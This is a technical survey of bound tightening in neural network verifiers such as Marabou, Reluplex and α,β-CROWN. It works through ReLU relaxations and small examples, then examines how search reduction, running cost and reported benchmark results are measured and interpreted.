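# Ablation Studies of Bound Tightening in Neural Network Verifiers: Search Reduction and Running Cost

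## How bound tightening works and how its benefit and cost are measured

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network never produces an unsafe output for any input in a given range, or finding an input for which it does. A *complete* verifier always settles the question if it has enough time. It divides the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Bound tightening is any procedure that derives a narrower interval for a neuron's possible values while keeping the interval sound, meaning that it still contains every value the neuron can take. Narrower intervals let the verifier discard cases without examining them, but on some problems computing the intervals takes more time than it saves.

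Researchers study this balance with ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component of a system and keep the rest fixed. Two verifiers appear repeatedly in these experiments, Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Marabou is an open-source solver from Stanford, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and other institutions that runs on ordinary processors. α,β-CROWN runs mainly on graphics processors (GPUs).

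### Queries, phases and case splits

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, define a verification query as a network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of outputs, which usually describes unsafe behaviour. The query is SAT (satisfiable) if some permitted input, called a counterexample, produces an output in the unsafe set. It is UNSAT if no such input exists, and then the safety property holds. For an image classifier, the permitted inputs might be all images whose pixels each differ from a given picture by at most a small ε, and the unsafe outputs might be those where a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

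Most networks in this literature use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It has two linear pieces, or phases. In the active phase the output equals the input, and in the inactive phase the output is zero. The rest of the network computes only weighted sums plus constants. So once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the whole network is a single linear formula in its inputs, and a linear program (LP), which computers solve quickly, can decide the query. The difficulty is that N ReLUs can have up to 2^N combinations of phases, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes.

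Verifiers avoid listing all of these. They first apply quick but incomplete reasoning to the original query. If that is inconclusive, they make a case split, choosing one ReLU and creating a subproblem for each of its two phases. They treat each subproblem the same way. The subproblems form a binary tree rooted at the original query, and each node is also called a search state. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers, including Marabou's predecessor Reluplex, are special cases of this scheme. The search can stop with SAT as soon as one node yields a counterexample, but it can answer UNSAT only after closing every branch.

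A solver does not need to split a ReLU if the bounds on its input already determine its phase. Suppose the solver knows that the input x lies in the interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every input under consideration, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive. If l < 0 < u, the phase is open and the neuron is called *unstable*. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) observes that a neuron can be unstable over the whole query but stable over the part of it that one subproblem covers. This is why many solvers recompute bounds after each split.

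For an unstable ReLU the solver needs a linear relaxation, a set of linear inequalities that contain every point of the function and some extra points. The standard choice is a triangle. With y as the ReLU's output, it is

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The true function runs along the two lower edges, and the rest of the triangle is slack: outputs that the relaxation permits but the neuron cannot produce. The triangle's area is |l|u/2.

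If tightening [l, u] gives an interval that no longer straddles zero, the triangle collapses to a line and the neuron needs no split. If the interval still straddles zero, the triangle gets smaller. For example, going from [−4, 4] to [−2, 2] leaves the neuron unstable but cuts the triangle's area from 8 to 2, which may let the LP close a node that would otherwise have needed two children.

### A worked example

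Take a network with a single input x in [−1, 1] and these neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x + 2)
- h2 = ReLU(x + 1)
- z = h1 − h2 − 0.5
- y = ReLU(z)

The property to prove is that y always stays below 1, so an unsafe output is any y ≥ 1.

The simplest tightening method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound forward through the network one layer at a time. Here x + 2 lies in [1, 3] and x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so both of the first ReLUs are active, with h1 in [1, 3] and h2 in [0, 2]. The lower bound on z uses the smallest h1 and the largest h2, which gives 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5. The upper bound uses the largest h1 and the smallest h2, which gives 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5. The interval [−1.5, 2.5] straddles zero, so the ReLU on z counts as unstable.

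But these extremes can't occur together. h1 equals 1 only at x = −1, and h2 equals 2 only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic keeps the two ranges and forgets that both neurons depend on the same x. A symbolic method keeps the expressions instead:

z = (x + 2) − (x + 1) − 0.5 = 0.5

The x cancels, so z is 0.5 for every permitted input. Its ReLU is active, y is 0.5, and the solver proves the property without splitting.

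With only the interval bounds, the upper line of the triangle on [−1.5, 2.5] gives y ≤ 2.5(z + 1.5)/4, which is 1.25 at z = 0.5. Even an LP that includes the exact equations for h1, h2 and z would allow y to reach 1.25 and could not exclude y ≥ 1, so the solver has to split on the last ReLU. The inactive case requires z ≤ 0, which contradicts z = 0.5, and the active case gives y = z = 0.5, which is below 1. Both cases close after the search has visited three nodes, compared with one for the symbolic method.

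In a real network, many of the earlier neurons are also unstable, so exact expressions like these are not available. DeepPoly, which is Marabou's default method and closely related to CROWN, bounds each neuron by linear expressions and substitutes them back to the input. This preserves much of the cancellation. Solving an LP for each neuron's minimum and maximum gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

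### When the saving exceeds the cost

How much time a solver can reasonably spend on each round of bound tightening depends on how often it tightens. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that Marabou runs its standard bound analysis every time the search reaches a new state, so the analysis adds to the running time at every node.

Suppose that without some tightening procedure the search visits N0 nodes, and each takes time c. The procedure adds time d to every node and reduces the number of nodes to N1. The total time goes from N0·c to N1·(c + d), so the procedure pays only if

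N1/N0 < c/(c + d)

With c = 10 ms and d = 5 ms, the right-hand side is 2/3, so the tree must shrink by more than a third. A smaller reduction, say 25%, would lower the node count but make the solver 12.5% slower. But if a procedure removes one split from every path of a full binary tree, it removes slightly more than half of the nodes, which is worthwhile whenever d is no larger than c.

The threshold is very sensitive to c, which varies widely between solvers. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, report averages for both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. On UNSAT queries about a small aircraft-control network, their baseline Marabou took 142.2 seconds and 1,724 states, or about 82 ms per state. On one set of image classifiers, baseline α,β-CROWN, running on an A100 GPU, took 17.9 seconds and 9,096 states, or about 2 ms per state, even though those networks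 are far larger. To break even, a procedure with d = 5 ms would need to remove only about 6% of the nodes in the Marabou case but over 70% in the α,β-CROWN case. So a result from one solver may not carry over to another, even if the procedure tightens the bounds equally well in both.

The alternative is to run an expensive procedure once, at the root. If it costs R and leaves the cost of later nodes unchanged, then it pays only if

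R < (N0 − N1)·c

At 10 ms per node, cutting a tree from 1,000 nodes to 400 saves 6 seconds, so a root pass that takes 2 seconds gives a net saving of 4 seconds. On a query that needs only 21 nodes, the same pass loses time, because even a perfect procedure could save at most 200 ms. Slow root passes should therefore slow down easy queries and speed up hard ones. Shmuel and Katz found this pattern when they ran a slow analysis of small groups of neurons once at the start of Marabou's search. On most of their networks, Marabou with its default bounds was faster on the easier queries, and the version with the slower analysis caught up on the harder ones. They did not repeat the analysis at later nodes because they judged the added running time intolerable.

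Both conditions are simplifications, mainly because c is not constant. Nodes with fewer unstable neurons can be easier to process, while a procedure that adds inequalities to the LP can make every later node slower. There are also intermediate options. Bunel and colleagues note that recomputing every bound after every split can take too much computation, and that updating only some of the layers is enough on some problems. This reduces d but makes the tree somewhat larger.

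### Four measures of success

Counting unstable neurons before and after tightening is the most direct check on whether a procedure did anything, and the count doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. The count also matters for how hard a network is to verify. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) calls the number of ReLUs that need branching the main bottleneck for exact verification, and suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 need branching will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes ReluSplitter, a tool that makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function it computes stays the same.

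Still, the number of stabilised neurons predicts time saved poorly. It excludes neurons that stay unstable even if their triangle relaxations shrank, and it includes neurons that the solver would never have split on. A count taken at the root also omits the effects of tightening deeper in the search tree.

**Nodes.** The size of the search tree captures both effects of tightening, but not the time spent on each node. It is also undefined for a query that timed out, because only the number of nodes visited before the timeout is known. Tightening also affects it differently on SAT and UNSAT queries. An UNSAT proof has to close the whole tree, so better bounds tend to reduce the number of nodes. A SAT search ends at the first counterexample, and small changes in the order of exploration can make it end earlier or later. Davis and Wu saw this difference with a method that tests both phases of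 every unstable ReLU to learn facts about the others. On the aircraft-control queries in Marabou, the average number of states on solved UNSAT queries fell from 1,724 to 795. On SAT queries it nearly doubled, from 503 to 994, with 24 solved both with and without the method. Pooling the two kinds of query would obscure the clear gain on UNSAT queries.

**Solved queries.** The number of queries a solver finishes within a time limit reflects all of its running time and needs no special rule for timeouts. The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues report on ranks tools this way, because a correct answer earns the same points whether it arrives after one second or just before the limit. The measure is coarse, since the count doesn't change when a procedure halves or doubles the time on queries that the solver finishes either way. The result also depends on the limit. A slow root pass looks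 worse under a limit of two minutes than under one of several hours, because the solver has less time to make up for the time spent on the pass.

**Runtime.** Users ultimately care about runtime, but it is the easiest of these measures to misread. Published tables often give a *solved-only average*, the mean over the queries that a configuration finished, excluding timeouts. This average can rise even when a solver improves on every query. The invented example below has ten queries and a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

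| | Without tightening | With tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Eight easy queries | 10 s each | 5 s each |
| Ninth query | timeout | 410 s |
| Tenth query | timeout | timeout |
| Solved-only average | 10 s | 50 s |
| Average counting each timeout as 1,000 s | 208 s | 145 s |

With tightening, the solver is twice as fast on the easy queries and also solves a ninth query. Yet its average time over solved queries is five times as high, because that average now includes the ninth query, which accounts for most of the total.

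In one of Shmuel and Katz's experiments, the average solving time probably rose because the verifier solved a few slow queries that it had previously left unsolved. The network used LeakyReLUs, a variant of the ReLU with a small slope in place of the flat piece. With default bounds, Marabou solved 26 of 36 queries in 16 seconds on average. With the more compute-intensive root analysis, it solved 29 in 1,321 seconds on average, under a limit of 14,100 seconds. If the 26 queries took about as long as before, three additional ones at roughly 12,600 seconds each would explain the entire increase.

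A higher average can still reflect a real slowdown. With Davis and Wu's method, Marabou solved 137 UNSAT queries about handwritten digits instead of 102, and the average time rose from 12.8 to 37.7 seconds. The 35 additional queries could account for this increase if they averaged 110 seconds, so the two averages alone don't show whether other queries became slower. But the method spent a median of 38 seconds testing phases, about three times the old average for a whole query, so it seems likely that many easy queries also became slower.

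There are better ways to present the data, though each has its own bias. Counting every timeout as the full time limit keeps all queries in the average but understates how long the unfinished ones would have taken. Restricting the comparison to queries that both configurations solved removes the distortion in the table above, but it also removes the hard queries where tightening helps most. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) computes its time ratios over the queries that at least one of the approaches finished. This keeps the hard queries, but if an approach didn't finish, its time is known only to exceed the limit. The most informative option is usually to combine a query-by-query comparison with a cactus plot, which shows how many queries each configuration has solved by each point in time.

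### Ablations, tool comparisons and the usual benchmarks

A gain on any of these measures can be attributed to bound tightening only if the rest of the solver stays the same. Shmuel and Katz's experiment meets this condition well because they replaced the first run of DeepPoly at the root and kept DeepPoly for every later node. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies a method that simulates splits before choosing one. Its ablation varies how many levels ahead Marabou simulates, how many candidate neurons it evaluates, and whether it fixes the phases it discovers along the way.

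Wu and colleagues' paper provides a different kind of evidence by comparing two versions of Marabou. Across 745 queries, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. The newer version uses DeepPoly by default, while the early one used an older form of symbolic propagation. The comparison doesn't isolate DeepPoly's effect on speed, because the developers also replaced the main search procedure, reworked the LP engine and made one preprocessing step about 60 times faster.

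Competition rankings are even less useful for isolating the effect of bound tightening. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 queries and nnenum, another complete verifier, solved 1,378. But only α,β-CROWN had a GPU, nnenum entered only about half as many benchmarks, and the two tools search in quite different ways.

Even a clean ablation measures slightly more than the effect of tighter bounds, because solvers also use the bounds for other purposes. For example, BaBSR, the branching rule introduced by Bunel and colleagues, chooses the next neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the result. That estimate depends on the current intervals, so changing the tightening method also changes the order of splits. The measurement is still useful for someone deciding whether to switch a procedure on, since they will get the combined effect, but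 the same procedure may do better or worse under a different branching rule.

Three families of benchmarks appear again and again:

- ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers, and the competition version checks ten properties for a total of 186 queries.
- MNIST robustness queries ask whether a classifier of handwritten digits, usually with 784 pixels as input, keeps its answer under every small change to a given image.
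- CIFAR robustness queries ask the same about colour photographs with 3,072 input values, typically on larger convolutional networks, with ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100.

The measured benefit of tightening depends on the choice of queries as well as the network. To make the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark more challenging, its proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could already verify. On those images, additional tightening would only have added running time. A gain measured on the remaining images therefore probably overstates the benefit for someone who runs the verifier on every image.

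## Tightening on simplex tableau rows in Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, the solver that Marabou grew out of, tightened bounds using the equations that its LP engine already held in memory. Deriving each new bound takes little computation because the solver uses only one equation. It is harder to establish how much time this saves, because the papers that introduced Reluplex and Marabou 2.0 contain no run with the procedure switched off. The available evidence is indirect: split counts, an experiment that varied how long the LP engine ran at each node, and a later analysis of which derived bounds the finished proofs needed.

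### From a tableau row to a fixed ReLU

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, keeps its equations in a table called the tableau. Each row writes one variable, known as a basic variable, as a weighted sum of the non-basic variables. Every solution has to satisfy the row, so the intervals of the variables on the right limit the variable on the left. For a row x = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, in which each variable xⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ]:

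- the new lower bound on x is the sum of cⱼlⱼ over the positive coefficients plus the sum of cⱼuⱼ over the negative ones
- the new upper bound on x is the sum of cⱼuⱼ over the positive coefficients plus the sum of cⱼlⱼ over the negative ones

The solver keeps a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one.

Suppose the input b of a ReLU currently lies in [−2, 5], so the neuron is unstable. The tableau contains the row b = 2p − q, with p in [1, 3] and q in [0, 1.5]. The right-hand side is at least 2·1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and at most 2·3 − 0 = 6, so the lower bound of b rises from −2 to 0.5, while the upper bound stays at 5. Now b is always positive, so the ReLU is active and the solver never has to split on it.

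Bounds can also propagate backwards. If another row implies that the ReLU's output is at most 4, then b is at most 4 too. Solving the same row for p gives p = (b + q)/2, which is at most (4 + 1.5)/2 = 2.75, so the upper bound on p falls from 3 to 2.75. Plain interval arithmetic would miss this because it runs only from the inputs to the outputs.

The bounds this procedure finds depend on which rows the tableau contains. In the worked example of the previous section, z = h1 − h2 − 0.5, with h1 in [1, 3] and h2 in [0, 2]. That row bounds z by [−1.5, 2.5], the same interval that interval arithmetic gives. But simplex searches for a solution by *pivoting*, which swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one and rewrites the other rows to match. If pivots make h1 and h2 basic, the tableau expresses both in terms of the input x, and the row for z becomes (x + 2) − (x + 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives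 an exact bound. Pivoting can therefore recover the cancellation that a symbolic method preserves by design, but only if the search reaches a suitable row.

### Reluplex's schedule and its results on ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended simplex to networks with ReLUs. The solver represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and lets the two be temporarily inconsistent. It first corrects any variable that lies outside its bounds. Then it looks for a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input and changes one of the two. It splits on a ReLU only after five such repairs, a threshold the developers chose by experiment. The threshold was meant to limit splitting to ReLUs that keep needing repair.

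After every pivot, Reluplex tightens bounds by applying the row rule to the entering variable, which has just become basic and so has a new row. Every few thousand pivots, it applies the rule to all the rows. General-purpose simplex solvers often tighten sparingly because of the overhead, but Katz and colleagues judged that eliminating ReLUs justified it.

Derived bounds also help close subproblems. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current subproblem has no solution and the solver can undo the last split. Sometimes it can undo several splits at once. For example, if the solver has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can discard splits six, seven and eight without exploring their other branches.

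The main experiment checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on nearly all 45 networks and others on just one. In the table, depth is the maximum number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in that row.

| Property | Networks and result | Total time (s) | Depth | Total splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 1 UNSAT | 463 | 55 | 88,388 |
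| 2 | 35 SAT | 82,419 | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 UNSAT | 28,156 | 22 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 UNSAT | 12,475 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 UNSAT | 19,355 | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 UNSAT | 180,288 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 timeout | | | |
| 8 | 1 SAT | 40,102 | 69 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 UNSAT | 99,634 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 UNSAT | 19,944 | 49 | 88,520 |

The finished runs took about 244 hours and 3 million splits in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and the average depth was between 21 and 69, so the solver left most ReLUs unsplit on any one path. Katz and colleagues credit tightening with much of this. They observed that once the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often eliminated all the others.

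That observation is the paper's most direct evidence for the procedure, but it has no control. Reluplex also tries to repair ReLUs before splitting on them, and a ReLU that never needs a fifth repair never causes a split, whether or not its bounds determine its phase. Conflict analysis removes further splits. The paper doesn't separate these effects, and it doesn't report how many ReLUs tightening eliminated or what share of the running time it took. Under the break-even condition from the previous section, a procedure that takes up 10% of the running time reduces the total running time if it removes more than 10% of the nodes. This condition can't be checked for Reluplex because neither percentage is available.

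The paper's other experiments vary the solver or the query rather than bound tightening. One compares two entire solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three in a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five, while Reluplex solved each of the eight in 2 to 93 seconds. In a robustness test around one input point, the time to prove the property fell from 14,560 seconds to 6 as the permitted change to each input shrank from 0.1 to 0.01. Smaller input ranges give tighter bounds throughout the network, so this result is consistent with the idea that loose bounds make queries slow to solve, but the test compares different queries under the same procedure.

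Later work on the same code didn't run the missing control experiment. When Marabou replaced Reluplex in 2019, its developers rewrote the simplex engine and added symbolic bound propagation at the same time, and they compared only complete tools. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Reluplex on the fully connected part of a digit classifier to generate misclassified images. It reports which digits could be misclassified as which others and how retraining affected accuracy, but it doesn't vary the tightening or report split counts or runtimes.

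### Cheaper propagation and cheaper splits in Marabou 2.0

Marabou 2.0 tightens bounds in several places. Before the search starts, a preprocessor propagates them through all the constraints and replaces ReLUs whose phase becomes fixed with linear equations. During the search, the solver also receives the bounds DeepPoly computes at each new state.

In the first version of Marabou, propagation during preprocessing could dominate the running time. Wu and colleagues made it about 60 times faster by changing a data structure, which presumably left the resulting bounds unchanged. A preprocessing pass that used to take a minute would take about a second, so it could save time overall on much easier queries. The speedup doesn't measure how many ReLUs the pass removes or how much search it saves.

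A second change made case splits cheaper. For a ReLU with input b and output f, Marabou 2.0 introduces an auxiliary variable a = f − b, which is never negative. The two phases then need only new bounds:

- active: b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, which forces f = b
- inactive: b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0, which forces f = 0

Adding an equation to the tableau would mean recomputing it from scratch, but changing a bound requires only a small update. The developers found that the simplex engine's running time fell by more than half. Memory use also fell sharply, because the solver no longer has to save the whole tableau at each split.

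The less time each node takes, the more nodes a tightening procedure must remove to reduce total running time. In the previous section's example, a procedure that added 5 ms to a 10 ms node had to remove more than a third of the nodes. If the node takes only 5 ms without tightening, the same procedure has to remove more than half. A procedure that saved time in an early version of Marabou could therefore slow down a later one, even if it produced the same bounds.

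The comparison between the two versions can't settle whether this happened. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the earlier version on more than half of the 745 queries, and median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. The queries came from four applications: loops in a robot's navigation, traffic signs seen through haze, activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks, and explanations of a digit classifier's decisions. Each run used one processor core and had a one-hour time limit.

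The results for individual queries vary widely, especially where a counterexample exists. On five UNSAT queries about one robot controller, the early version ran out of time, while Marabou 2.0 finished in 365 to 816 seconds. On one SAT query the time fell from 1,763 seconds to 0.5, but on another it rose from 0.2 seconds to 25.5. A new search order could cause changes like these in either direction.

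Both versions tightened bounds, so this comparison has no baseline without tightening. One of the many other changes between them, a new search procedure called DeepSoI, has its own experiments, including one directly relevant to tableau-row bounds.

### DeepSoI and the value of extra simplex runs

Reluplex's repairs can cycle, because fixing one ReLU may violate a linear constraint, and fixing that constraint may break the ReLU again. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replaced the repairs with an optimisation problem. They measure the error of a ReLU with input b and output f as the smaller of f − b and f. If b = 1, the error is 2 when f = 3 and zero when f = 1. A solution of the linear relaxation is also a solution for the real network exactly when the sum of these errors over all ReLUs is zero.

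Simplex can't minimise this sum directly, because each term is the smaller of two expressions. DeepSoI therefore chooses one expression for every ReLU, which gives a linear cost that simplex can minimise. Then it switches the choice for one random ReLU and minimises again. It always accepts a switch that lowers the cost and occasionally accepts one that raises it, which helps it escape local minima. If the cost reaches zero, it has found a counterexample. After a set number T of rejected switches, the solver makes a case split.

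The paper's main ablation measures the effect of the search procedure with the starting bounds held fixed. All configurations started from DeepPoly bounds and had an hour for each of 990 queries on 11 networks. A baseline that solved a single linear relaxation at each node finished 463 queries. With DeepSoI and the same branching rule, the solver finished 711, or 53% more. The baseline wasn't Reluplex's repair procedure, so this isn't the exact gain from the switch in Marabou 2.0, but it shows that the search procedure alone could account for much of the difference between the versions.

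A smaller experiment comes closer to testing row tightening, because each switch that DeepSoI tries requires another simplex run, which visits new tableau rows and can derive new bounds. Wu and colleagues varied T on 360 queries about digit recognition and aircraft taxiing, using Marabou's own simplex engine, which keeps these bounds for later runs. They also fixed the order in which the solver splits on neurons. The averages below cover UNSAT queries that were solved under every setting, and the last row divides average time by average states.

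| Rejections allowed (T) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| UNSAT queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Average search states | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |
| Average time (s) | 97.75 | 129.0 | 83.6 | 108.1 | 137.0 | 187.8 |
| Time per state (ms) | 7.5 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 21.0 |

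Going from T = 1 to T = 3 cut the number of states by 53% but the time by only 14%, because each state took nearly twice as long. The tree was smallest at T = 4, but the solver was slower than at T = 1. The extra simplex runs therefore saved time overall only at T = 3, and the saving was small.

Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller trees to the reused bounds and infer that simplex finds some bounds that DeepPoly misses. Their explanation is plausible, because the extra runs can't find a counterexample to an UNSAT query, and the fixed splitting order rules out better choices of neuron. But they didn't repeat the experiment with bound reuse switched off, and more bounds alone wouldn't explain why the trees grew again at T = 5 and T = 6. It's also unclear how many queries the averages cover, because the text gives 95 commonly solved UNSAT queries, but no setting solved more than 91.

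### Which learned bounds a finished proof needs

Another way to examine tightening is to check afterwards which tightened bounds each of the solver's conclusions depended on. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) did this in a version of Marabou that records a proof of each UNSAT answer for a separate program to check, though its purpose was to make the proofs smaller.

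The proof has the same tree shape as the search. For each leaf, it stores one weight per tableau row. The weighted sum of the rows must equal zero, so the leaf has no solution if the sum's largest possible value under the current bounds is negative. The proof also stores *lemmas*, bounds that Marabou derived through a ReLU or another activation function, each with its own weights. Proofs don't yet include network-level analyses such as DeepPoly, so the lemmas come from tableau rows and the activation functions.

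The paper works through a small network whose output is y = f2 + 2·f3, where f2 and f3 are ReLU outputs. The input of the second ReLU is −2·f1 and that of the third is b3 = f1, where f1 is the output of an earlier ReLU. The query asks whether y can be −1 or less. Since f1 can't be negative, the row for the second ReLU's input gives it an upper bound of zero. The neuron is inactive, and the solver stores the lemma f2 ≤ 0. From another row it derives the lemma b3 ≤ 0. Adding up weighted rows then gives

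−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y = 0

With f1, f2 and f3 at their lower bounds of 0, b3 at 0 and y at −1, the left side is at most −2. That contradicts the equation, so the query is UNSAT.

The dependency analysis starts from this contradiction. A variable with a positive coefficient contributes its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient contributes its lower bound. The contradiction therefore uses the upper bound on b3, which came from a lemma, but only the lower bound on f2. It does not depend on the lemma f2 ≤ 0, even though that lemma had fixed the phase of a ReLU. The algorithm marks the b3 lemma as needed, examines the weights that proved it, and repeats the process for the earlier lemmas it depends on. It deletes unmarked lemmas once the solver has finished the part of the tree where they apply.

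A second step removes lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. Before the solver learned b3 ≤ 0, the upper bound on b3 was 1. Restoring that bound raises the total from −2 to −1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need this lemma either. One version of the step removes as many lemmas as possible from each contradiction separately. A global version first tries to remove lemmas that depend on many others, since removing one may make a whole chain of lemmas unnecessary.

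Isac and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. The table reports proof size as the average number of lemmas and leaves per UNSAT query, before and after the global version. The last two columns show the change in verification time, first relative to the original solver and then relative to a solver with the new data structures but no dependency analysis.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Removed | Time vs original | Time vs new data structures |
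|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 82% | +8% | +7% |
| Control-system certificates | 163,592 | 51,493 | 69% | +20% | +23% |
| MNIST classifier | 49,202 | 11,550 | 77% | +10% | +14% |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,847 | 37% | −1% | +7% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 69% | +7% | +11% |
| Text classifiers | 55,067 | 10,063 | 82% | +8% | +11% |

The paper summarises these results as proofs 37% to 82% smaller, with 7% to 20% more verification time. The time range leaves out the wine classifier, where verification time fell slightly. The last column, which better isolates the effect of the analysis, shows that it added time on every benchmark. On the wine classifier, the new data structures saved more time than the analysis added.

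The paper doesn't count lemmas and leaves separately, but a valid proof must keep every leaf, so the method removed only lemmas. On ACAS Xu, it removed about 249,000 lemmas per query and left at most 53,000. At least 82% of the bounds that Marabou had learned through activation functions were therefore unnecessary for the final proof. The first step alone, which only traces dependencies, cut the average proof size to 59,231.

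Storing all these bounds also uses memory when the solver produces proofs. With 16 GB of memory and five hours per query, the original solver finished 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. With dependency tracing alone, it finished 151 and never ran out of memory. The global version produced smaller proofs on average than dependency tracing alone, but finished only 140 queries. On the wine classifier, where the method removed the smallest share of lemmas, the number of solved queries fell from 175 to 172 with either version.

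A bound can be absent from the proof and still have shortened the search, so the 82% of tightening on ACAS Xu that the proofs did not use was not necessarily wasted. The lemma f2 ≤ 0 fixed a neuron's phase, so the solver had no reason to split on it. In a larger query, where the linear constraints aren't yet contradictory, a solver without that lemma might split on this neuron and then have to close both branches. Bounds also influence which solution simplex finds next, and this affects which ReLUs the solver repairs and where it splits.

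The second step also relies on information that isn't available when the solver derives a bound. The solver can discard the bound on b3 only because the contradiction it later finds has enough slack to hold without it. Conversely, a lemma that remains in the proof may have taken more time to derive than it saved in search. A direct test would be to rerun the solver without the removed lemmas and compare the search trees, but Isac and colleagues didn't do this. They do suggest using the dependency analysis during the search to derive conflict clauses, which are learned rules that exclude combinations of phases already shown to be impossible.

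## Interval, symbolic and DeepPoly bounds compared inside Marabou

Marabou gets some of its bounds from tableau rows and others from a module that works through the network layer by layer. Wu and colleagues list seven analyses in this module, three of which need no external LP solver: interval propagation, symbolic bound tightening and DeepPoly. In that order, the bounds usually become tighter and each pass takes more computation.

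### The three methods on one small network

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly with a small example. A slightly simplified version shows how the three methods differ. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and the network computes:

- a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- c1 = ReLU(a1 + a2)
- c2 = ReLU(a1 − a2)
- y = c1 + c2

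The true maximum of y is 4, at x1 = x2 = 1.

Interval propagation bounds both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 in [−2, 2], so a1 and a2 lie in [0, 2]. Then a1 + a2 lies in [0, 4] and a1 − a2 in [−2, 2], which gives y ≤ 4 + 2 = 6. The bound is loose because a1 and a2 can't both equal 2, since that would require x2 to be both 1 and −1.

Symbolic bound tightening bounds each neuron with linear expressions in the network's inputs instead of with numbers. Marabou's developers cite *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which presented the method as part of a verifier called ReluVal. The expressions are exact as long as every ReLU is stable. At an unstable ReLU, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with zero, and it replaces the upper expression with its largest value if that expression can be negative. In the small network, both ReLUs in the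 first layer are unstable, so a1 and a2 become plain intervals again and the method again gives y ≤ 6.

*Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer form of symbolic propagation that keeps the upper line of the triangle relaxation at an unstable ReLU. In this example, the line gives a1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding these gives c1 ≤ x1 + 2, and a similar step gives c2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/4 + 1.5. The bounds on c1 and c2 together give y ≤ 5. Marabou's implementation of symbolic propagation may treat unstable neurons this way rather than as ReluVal does.

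DeepPoly bounds each neuron by expressions in the previous layer and then substitutes backwards until only inputs remain. Since a1 + a2 is never negative, c1 equals a1 + a2. The triangle's upper line gives c2 ≤ (a1 − a2)/2 + 1. So

y ≤ (a1 + a2) + (a1 − a2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·a1 + 0.5·a2 + 1

Substituting the upper lines for a1 and a2 gives y ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3, which is at most 4.5. This bound is tighter than 5 because a2 raises c1 but lowers c2, and back-substitution combines the two effects before it bounds a2. Forward propagation uses the highest value of a2 for c1 and the lowest for c2, although a2 can't take both at once.

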